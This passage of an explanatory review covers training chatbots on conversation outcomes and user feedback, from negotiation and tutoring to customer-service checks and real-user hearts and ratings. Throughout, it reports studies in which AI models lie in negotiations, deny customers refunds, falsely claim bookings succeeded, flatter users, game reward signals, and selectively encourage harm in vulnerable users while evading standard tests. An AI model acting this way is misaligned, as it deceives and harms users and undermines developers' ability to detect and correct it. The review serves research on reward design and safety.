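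Training the buyer moved the price in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the available gain, and the buyer's honesty fell by 0.35 points. Training the seller moved the price in the seller's favour by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm, and the seller's honesty fell by up to 0.72 points. In the 47% case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by trading. When one model learned to play both sides, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

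The researchers also removed the messages, leaving only the offers, to test what the messages contributed. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller kept its price advantage but closed 2.5% of deals instead of 63%.

The honesty scores call for some caution. The only human check was by one of the researchers, who reviewed 20 conversations. A second judge model ranked the experiments in almost the same order but used a different threshold between misleading and lying. Models without this training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also dishonest when they knew more than the other side. They scored only between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

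Lying may also help negotiators. *PieArena* (2026) found that telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share of the deal about 3 percentage points larger. This correlation covers only completed deals, so it leaves out any deals that lying prevented.

But a self-interested reward doesn't always make a model lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had a business incentive to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, to separate lies from ignorance. With the incentive alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53% of cases, GPT-5.5 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. Training a few open models on rewards that favoured the company did not increase their lying beyond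 what chance could explain, while training for honesty reduced it. The training runs were small, so they could have missed a modest increase. Still, they suggest that the effect in *Used Car Salesbots?* depends on the model and the task.

Developers can include honesty in the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* for a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. A model plays the buyer, and the penalty measures how far the conversation moves the buyer's beliefs about the house away from the truth. This measure catches a seller who misleads by leaving things out, and it matched people's judgements of deception better than counting false statements did.

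| Seller (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) | Task reward | Buyer misled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

In the last row, task reward fell by about a quarter, which would matter to a company that sells houses. The paper describes this result as a 77.6% reduction in deception without a significant sacrifice in performance. Some loss of reward may be unavoidable, because a buyer who knows that a house has no garage has less reason to visit. Imitating filtered dialogues removed less deception but did not lower task reward, so it may be the better first step.

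### Tutors who give the answer away

The person who loses out in negotiation is usually the other party, but in tutoring it can be the user. A student who types in a correct answer may have copied the tutor's last message rather than understood the method.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor Llama-3.1-8B, which played the student, on 10,000 maths problems. After each conversation, the student model tried the problem several times. The tutor's reward was

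reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The judge, a larger Qwen model, checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether its guidance was helpful. It made each check twice, and a single rejection triggered the penalty λ.

Suppose a student always succeeds after hearing the answer, and succeeds 60% of the time after a good hint. Giving the answer earns 1 − λ and giving the hint earns 0.6 on average, so the hint earns more only if λ is above 0.4. On a harder problem, where hints work only 20% of the time, λ has to be above 0.8. If λ is at least 1, giving the answer never earns more than zero, provided the judge always notices it.

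The next table shows the results on 500 new problems. A different model counted the conversations in which the tutor revealed the solution, and the teaching score comes from a reward model that was not used in training.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success, in points | Answer given away | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
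| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judges only, no reward for solving | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

With no penalty, the tutor gave the answer away in nine conversations out of ten and had the highest success rate of all the trained versions. With the largest penalty, it rarely gave the answer away, and the student still improved almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor. The results in the middle rows don't rise or fall steadily with the penalty, probably because training runs vary, so a developer couldn't choose the best λ from this table with much confidence. Without the reward for solving, the trained tutor withheld the answer and taught the student very little.

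A penalty works only as well as the judge that applies it. A tutor might do every step and then ask, "So what is 40 plus 2?", which leaves the student nothing to learn even though the tutor hasn't stated the answer.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, added a separate teaching score instead of a penalty, and rewarded one message at a time by what the student would do next:

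score = λ × (predicted chance that the student's next reply is correct) + (1 − λ) × (teaching score)

The researchers set λ to 0.5. GPT-4o gave the teaching score, considering whether the message was accurate, identified the student's mistake, offered a useful hint, withheld the answer and encouraged the student. For each point in a conversation, the researchers collected messages from human tutors and three language models, and formed a preference pair from any two messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs.

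The easiest way to get a correct next reply is to ask an easy question. Suppose a trivial question has a 95% chance of a correct reply and a teaching score of 0.4, while a demanding hint has a 55% chance and a teaching score of 0.9. Their totals are 0.675 and 0.725. The hint is the better message and ranks higher because of its teaching score, but the gap is below 0.1, so the pair would not enter the training data.

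The predicted chance of a correct student reply was 0.65 with the trained tutor, compared with 0.47 when the same model had only learned to imitate GPT-4o, 0.49 with GPT-4o itself and 0.45 with the human tutors. The trained tutor's teaching score was 9.37 out of 10, almost the same as GPT-4o's. However, the predictions came from the same student model that supplied the training scores, so the tutor may have learned to exploit the student model's errors. Given one correct and one incorrect reply, the student model ranks the correct one as more likely only about 76% of the time.

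Both studies used models as students. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation. They mention earlier findings that some students learned more from chatting with a language model, while others came to rely on it too much. A simulated student is a particularly weak substitute here because its parameters stay the same throughout the conversation. Llama solved more problems afterwards because the tutor's messages were still in its input, whereas a real student might sit an exam a week later without them. A convincing trial would have real students work with one tutor or the other and later take a test on new problems without help. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues write that good tutoring should prepare students for similar problems, but their reward depends on how the student does on the problem that the tutor has just explained.

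### Checking what a support agent did

Customer service has a more solid result, because a successful conversation usually changes a record. *τ-bench* (2024) is a set of such tasks. A language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, such as exchanging an item from an order. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's written policy and use software tools to change the database. At the end,

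reward = (1 if the final database is exactly right, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave all the required information, otherwise 0)

*Counsel* (2026) explains that the required information might be the price the customer has to pay. Because the score for the exchange is multiplied by the score for the information, an agent that makes the right exchange but leaves out the price gets a reward of zero.

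This check prevents one common way of pleasing a rater, which is to claim an action that was never taken. An agent that writes "I've refunded your order" without issuing the refund may satisfy the customer for the moment, but the database will be unchanged. The check is also attractive as a training reward because it needs no LLM judge. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking to users. It tests them on *τ-bench*, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and on a successor with 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, as in real technical support.

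An exact check can miss important failures because it covers only what the developer wrote into it. The agent may ask for the order number four times, or change the order before the customer has agreed, and still leave the database in the correct state. It can pass a check for required information by listing every price it can find. If the policy forbids the customer's request, the correct outcome may be an unchanged database. An agent that changes nothing would then pass that part of the check, whether it explained the policy kindly or ignored the question.

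The check can also be too strict. Each task has one correct database, so an agent would fail if it found the customer a better exchange than the task's author had thought of.

The most serious problem is that somebody has to decide which final database state counts as correct. In the study of customer-service lies, the agent might know that a shopper was owed a refund to their card while the company would prefer to keep the money. If the company defined store credit as the successful result, software would verify that result perfectly, and training would reward the agent for withholding the refund.

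### The user's mood as a reward

Emotional support conversations have no database to check, so *RLVER* (2025) measures the result by a simulated user's emotion score and uses that score as the reward. The paper reports that a medium-sized model trained this way matched much larger commercial models on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of emotional support, and kept its general reasoning ability. The previous section described related methods that score the change after every reply.

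*RLVER* calls these rewards "verifiable", but in a weaker sense than for rewards checked against a database. The simulator produces scores in a consistent way, so the reward does not depend on each new rater's judgment. The scores can still be systematically wrong about people. Nobody has verified that a person who received the same replies would feel better, and the paper's summary of its results mentions no trial with people in distress.

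Even an accurate mood score would be the wrong target in some conversations. If a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feels proud of it, praise will improve their mood more than a warning. The refusal scenarios in *EIBench* guard against this, because without such cases, agreeing with the user is often the easiest way to raise the score. A policy trained on the final mood score might also learn to end conversations cheerfully, since that score doesn't measure how the user feels the next morning.

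### All-or-nothing, graded and mixed rewards

The reward in *τ-bench* is all or nothing, which is hard to exploit but gives a weak agent little to learn from. Many of these experiments compare conversations in groups, as Baldo and colleagues did with replies, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every conversation fails. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, every conversation fails in about 66% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 50%, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups.

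Graded rewards avoid most of that waste. A buyer that usually saves $5 can learn from a conversation in which it saved $8, and a tutor can learn when its student goes from succeeding in two of eight attempts to three. But partial credit can be dangerous for database tasks. Changing a flight, for example, means cancelling the old booking and making a new one. An agent that only cancels could earn credit for completing half the steps, even though it left the customer worse off than before the conversation.

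Mixed rewards add points for other things, such as using the tools correctly. Those points help early in training, when successful results are rare, but they can also distort it. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, used the reward

R = 0.5 × valid messages + 0.5 × working tool calls + 0.5 × consistent offers + share of the gain

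where each part runs from 0 to 1. An agent loses consistency points if it accepts a worse offer than one it has already rejected, or proposes terms worse than those the other side has turned down. The share of the gain is 0 if there is no deal, and also 0 if the agent accepts a deal that loses money.

The researchers first trained Qwen3 models to imitate conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, and then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, and the share of possible deals that the 14-billion-parameter seller closed fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99%, but the seller's share of the gain ended at 40%, about the same as before any training.

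Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for loss-making deals, because it scores them the same as a sensible refusal, so agreeing never lowers an agent's score. The results for their smaller seller fit this explanation. When no profitable deal was possible, it still made a deal in 4% of conversations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. By contrast, Liu and colleagues included a penalty of −1 for exceeding the budget, which cut over-budget offers from about 10% to 0.1%.

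The tie between refusals and bad deals can't be the whole explanation. After imitation, the 8-billion-parameter buyer closed about 70% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and kept 41% of the gain in each, for an average of 0.28 per conversation. After reinforcement learning, it still closed about 70% but kept only 20% of the gain, which halved the average to 0.14. This average was the only part of the reward that measured the result. Perhaps the other parts made up for the loss, since together they were worth up to 1.5 points and the result only 1. The consistency points may also have encouraged early agreement, because an agent that accepts the first offer has rejected nothing and can't contradict itself.

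The tutoring penalty is also a mixed reward, and it worked better. One likely reason is that it discouraged the specific shortcut that the main reward encouraged, while points for well-formed messages do nothing to discourage a bad deal.

### Luck and the other party

The result of a conversation depends on both sides. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer earned 0.77 against the seller it had practised with, 0.41 against GPT-5.4 and 0.12 against a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer. If one conversation has an easy seller and another a stubborn one, the difference in reward is due more to the sellers than to the buyer's messages. Comparing several conversations about the same product with the same seller removes much of this effect.

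Chance still affects the result of a conversation. The simulated customer in *τ-bench* may mention a crucial detail in one conversation and omit it in the next, even if the agent hasn't changed. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) therefore averages results over five runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of the 115 retail tasks, its score on a single run has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points from chance alone, and averaging five runs reduces this to 2.1. In training, each reward is based on a single conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reduce one source of noise in the reward by letting the student attempt the problem several times after each conversation, which takes far less computation than repeating the conversation.

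Averaging can't correct for a partner who is always too easy. In the study of customer-service lies, customers started with different levels of trust in the agent. The 11 models that lied most did so at a rate of about 38% under a business incentive, whatever the customer's level of trust. But their lies succeeded about 18% of the time with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones, who checked fewer of the agent's claims. For an agent trained on the company's result, lying would therefore work about three times as often with trusting customers. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulated users are cooperative and polite, so developers who train with them may be rewarding dishonesty more than they would with real people.

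## What deployed chatbots show about satisfaction and engagement as rewards

A company with a popular chatbot can learn from real users instead of simulated ones. Some users rate a reply, and many more give indirect evidence about it by rewording their request, leaving, or coming back the next day. Collecting these signals costs almost nothing, but users choose whether to provide them, and none directly measures whether the conversation helped.

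### Who leaves a signal and who doesn't

The table runs from the most direct expression of approval to the least direct.

| Signal | What it expresses | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of a chat | A verdict on the whole conversation | People who leave first or skip the question |
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one reply | People without a strong reaction |
| Heart or other emoji | Warmth towards one reply | People doing practical tasks |
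| Correction in the next message | What was wrong, in the user's words | People who give up, fix it themselves or miss the mistake |
| Request for a new reply | The first reply wasn't good enough | The same people |
| Conversation length | The user kept going | Nobody, but the reason is unknown |
| Return visit | The user came back | Nobody, but the reason is unknown |

Ratings can be too uniform to be very useful. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes Chai, an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters. The app asked for a star rating on 5% of replies. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum, and fewer than 2% were one star.

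Emoji reactions are much rarer. Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a reply and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found hearts on about 0.1% of messages. They clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at a friendly goodbye.

Such clustering can distort the training data. Suppose 900 people ask for a cover letter and 1% of them leave a heart, while 100 people chat for company and 10% of them do. The letters get 9 hearts and the companionship chats get 10, so more than half of the positive labels come from a tenth of the users. A reward model that reads the conversation can learn that letters seldom get hearts. But its training data contains very few letters that did, so it may score letters by what earns hearts in companionship chats.

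Corrections are more common, although estimates for the WildChat logs vary widely. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies 26.5% of user messages as another attempt at a request, with feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of multi-turn conversations, which works out to about 6% of their messages. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 conversations by hand and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback.

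Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. A user who replies to a draft letter with "it's for night shifts" may be complaining about the draft or just giving the next instruction. Automatic detection also adds errors. In full conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had labelled, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

A user's silence is the hardest response to interpret. The record can be identical whether the chatbot wrote the user an excellent letter or a generic one that the user sent without noticing the problem.

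### Rewarding longer chats

Irvine and colleagues used signals that every Chai user leaves. In one set of labels, they labeled a reply as good if the user sent at least one or two more messages. In another, they labeled it as good if the user didn't ask for a replacement. They trained small reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of four candidate replies from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The table shows the change over 30 days, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

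| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer who chose among the three labels by conversation length alone would have picked the one that did the least to bring people back. If the published margins of around 4.5 points are standard errors, the gap in retention between the first two rows is about two standard errors, which is more suggestive than conclusive.

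One reason may be that the continuation label counts the end of every conversation as a failure. That is often reasonable for an entertainment app, but in the cover-letter case it would mark the finished letter as a bad reply because the user took it and left. Conversation length also depends on more than the reply. For example, adding a one-second delay shortened Chai conversations by about 3%.

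*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) shows how such labels change what a chatbot says. Pang, Roller and colleagues took 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot had sent to the public and labelled each one by the user's next message. A classifier trained on a label then chose among 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen reply with the original model's, and GPT-3.5 checked both for unwanted behaviour.

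| What counted as a good reply | Wins minus losses, in points | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| The user answered at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any answer at all produced the largest share of controversial replies, perhaps because people find provocation hard to ignore. Selecting for joy halved that share. The percentages seem to come from samples of about 200 replies, so the rise in unfriendliness amounts to roughly seven replies and could be chance. The drop in controversy under the joy label is harder to dismiss as chance.

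All the labels in the table made the chatbot seek information more often, but with the joy label, the share of replies seeking off-topic information rose from 3% to 8%. An engagement reward can encourage questions that just keep the user talking as easily as questions that improve the answer.

More recently, companies have tried to reward chatbots for holding users' attention without rewarding padding. Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, a company post about chatbots for companionship and interactive fiction, describes a reward based on reading time, further messages and return visits. Reading time counts only if the reply scores high enough on a separate measure of quality. Kaon reports that users sent 22.7% more messages and that 14.6% more new users were still active after a week, with a margin of 3.9 points.

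The company doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the model it used for comparison, and a limited search found no independent check. One of its methods pairs replies from different points in the same conversation and treats the one the user read more slowly as better. Those replies answer different messages, and people also read slowly when they are confused. The Chai experiment is better evidence that a reward can bring users back, because its methods are public and it followed users for a month. But it was also run by a company on its own app, and its chatbot is now very old.

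### Learning from corrections

A user's correction often explains what they wanted, so it contains more information than approval or disapproval alone. Shi and colleagues turned such messages into preference pairs. They used GPT-4 to find messages that expressed dissatisfaction, and treated the reply before each one as the rejected reply. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and wrote the preferred reply with that summary in its instructions. The dataset contains 20,281 examples, and the paper reports that training on it improved models on standard benchmarks and on a test that judged replies against a checklist of users' own preferences.

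These pairs could teach a policy to invent details when it should ask for them, because the improved reply can contain facts that are missing from the prompt. In the cover-letter case, the user sees a generic draft and then says that the job is night shifts at a children's hospital. The improved letter mentions the hospital, but the prompt in the training pair ends before the user mentions it.

Jin and colleagues, at Meta, also rewrote replies using the user's next message. They added a summary of the user's earlier conversations so the policy could learn that person's usual preferences. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs, they had OpenAI's o3 imitate the user and compare the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's originals.

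| Training | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Replies rewritten without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Replies rewritten with the user's feedback | 52.0% |

Rewriting alone produced most of the improvement, and the feedback added 5.7 points. Ten people also judged 50 turns each and preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 people.

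The method depended heavily on using reward models to filter out poor examples. The gain on the user-based test was 23.4 points with filtering and only 2.5 without it. Users had given harmful feedback, contradicted their earlier requests or asked for things most people wouldn't want. Filtering removes that noise, but it also discards users' corrections that an existing reward model scores poorly. Some complaints also no longer matched the transcript, because Llama had rewritten the assistant's side of the logs.

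Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to WildChat messages and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on these replies. The table compares scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer tasks from real users.

| Replies used in training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
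|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, the one that used the content of the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, and that training on unspoken wishes may teach a model to follow instructions less closely. Their explanation fits the problem with the hospital letter.

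Praise was unreliable as well. In logs from the Chatbot Arena website, messages that led to praise were of slightly lower quality than random ones, and in both collections they were slightly more toxic. Some users were praising the model for ignoring its safety training, so a developer who rewards all praised replies would also reward replies that ignore that training.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges are partly at fault. They planted errors in strong answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, they swapped cause and effect, or deleted the condition from a command so that it erased every user account. A model then revised each answer with or without a simulated complaint. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

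| Model revising the answer | Planted errors fixed, without and with feedback | Real complaints resolved, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3%, 95.6% | 70%, 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7%, 77.9% | 26%, 53% |

Feedback clearly helped. But when only the revision with feedback had fixed the planted error in Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred it just 54.6% of the time. For real complaints the figure was 34%. The judge could also declare a tie, so 50% isn't the chance rate, but both figures are poor for cases where one answer was supposed to be right and the other wrong.

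The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints, because the automatic check of whether an error had been fixed agreed well with people on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but much less on real complaints (0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real complaints may therefore be mistakes in the labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only the 47.9% of complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan has given useful feedback, but it would be wrong to make every pasta recipe vegan.

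The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Complaints identify real faults, and judges who can't see a complaint may undervalue the corrected answer. But a policy shouldn't necessarily learn to give that answer before the user has explained the problem.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, which they used as a sign of approval. They added the model's score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety while training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Real users then talked to one of three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

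| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward model predicted hearts from real users well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts. But hearts were a poor goal for training, because people often leave one when saying goodbye, and the policy learned to produce farewells. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered gibberish by wishing the user a fantastic day and repeated the farewell at every turn. Both trained versions also ended replies with a question about half as often as before.

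Rewarding a chatbot when users continue the conversation tends to prolong it, and rewarding hearts can end it too soon. Neither reward depends on whether users have finished what they came to do.

The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to return. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of returning. If that relationship were causal and held for tiny changes, the extra hearts would raise the odds by about 0.02%. It may not be causal, since sociable people may both leave more hearts and return more often.

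The trained chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, which most people may not want. Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, and it classed 84.5% as preferring a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one. The two services attract different people, and these preferences were inferred rather than stated. But users who want a serious answer have little reason to press a heart when they get one.

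Rewarding hearts also worked against safety, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

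The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has a tenth of the primary reward's weight, the honest reply wins by 0.73 to 0.68. If that weight rises to three tenths and the scores stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 0.84 to 0.79, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

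OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs reward, so the case is good evidence of what the combined update did but weaker evidence of how much that reward contributed.

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the version because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of both the training reward and the user trial, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well in the trial.

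In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its later account, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and take testers' impressions more seriously. It also announced an optional early-testing phase and fuller release notes. Most of these changes concern how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, which makes sense if no reward from users can reliably detect its own side effects.

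### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Flattery that reaches everyone is at least easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a small minority of users approve of harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B repeatedly on approval from simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.
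- When a booking failed, it learned to claim success, since the user couldn't see the error.
- When a user was unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree with extreme opinions.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model still learned to give it to those vulnerable users, while giving the others sensible advice. It could tailor its responses to get approval from both groups because the conversations contained hints about each user's character. The model did this even when the text didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

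A real assistant can get similar hints from its memory of past conversations. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. User summaries that help a policy personalise its replies would also help it identify users who respond well to flattery.

Williams and colleagues tried several safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data, including HH-RLHF, did little even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the filter caught lies about bookings but not attempts to talk users out of them, so the model stopped lying and started discouraging users, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

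Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect how training had changed the model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully. A test that samples ordinary users will rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

This experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit a small group of users, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward that behaviour. The researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of harmful replies, and call one of the four settings unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are old.

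### Whether users know their own interests

Developers who train on user feedback can reasonably reply that users know what their conversations were for, while paid raters judge other people's conversations by a company's guidelines. On this view, if people like a warm chatbot that agrees with them, a developer who decides they shouldn't have one is substituting its own taste for theirs.

The reply is strongest when users correct the assistant. Only the applicant knows that the job involves night shifts, so a panel of raters couldn't supply that fact. The reply is weaker when users know their own interests but lack the information to judge whether the assistant served them. A traveller can't tell that a booking failed, and shoppers in the *RLHS* experiment rated the worse assistant about as highly as the better one until they learned how their purchases had turned out.

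Rewarding return visits could partly solve this, since people should abandon an assistant whose advice goes wrong, but people also return out of habit or loneliness. The Chai results offer some support for using return visits, as the reward that prolonged chats most was not the one that brought the most people back. Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. They suggest that this training may have contributed, though nobody has shown that it did.

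The GPT-4o case supports both sides. Users' approval in the trial contributed to OpenAI's decision to release a bad update, but user feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem two days later. People can dislike flattery and still reward a flattering reply in the moment.

The live tests at Chai, Meta and Kaon counted messages, hearts and return visits, and the evidence on regret comes from simulated purchases. None of these tests measured whether users were better off. A direct test would randomly assign consenting users to an assistant trained on their approval or to the same assistant without that training. A month later, researchers would ask what people had done with the advice, whether they regretted it, and how they were feeling. The test would need enough participants to analyze separately those who were lonely or distressed at the start,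 because an average over everyone could hide harm to 2% of users.
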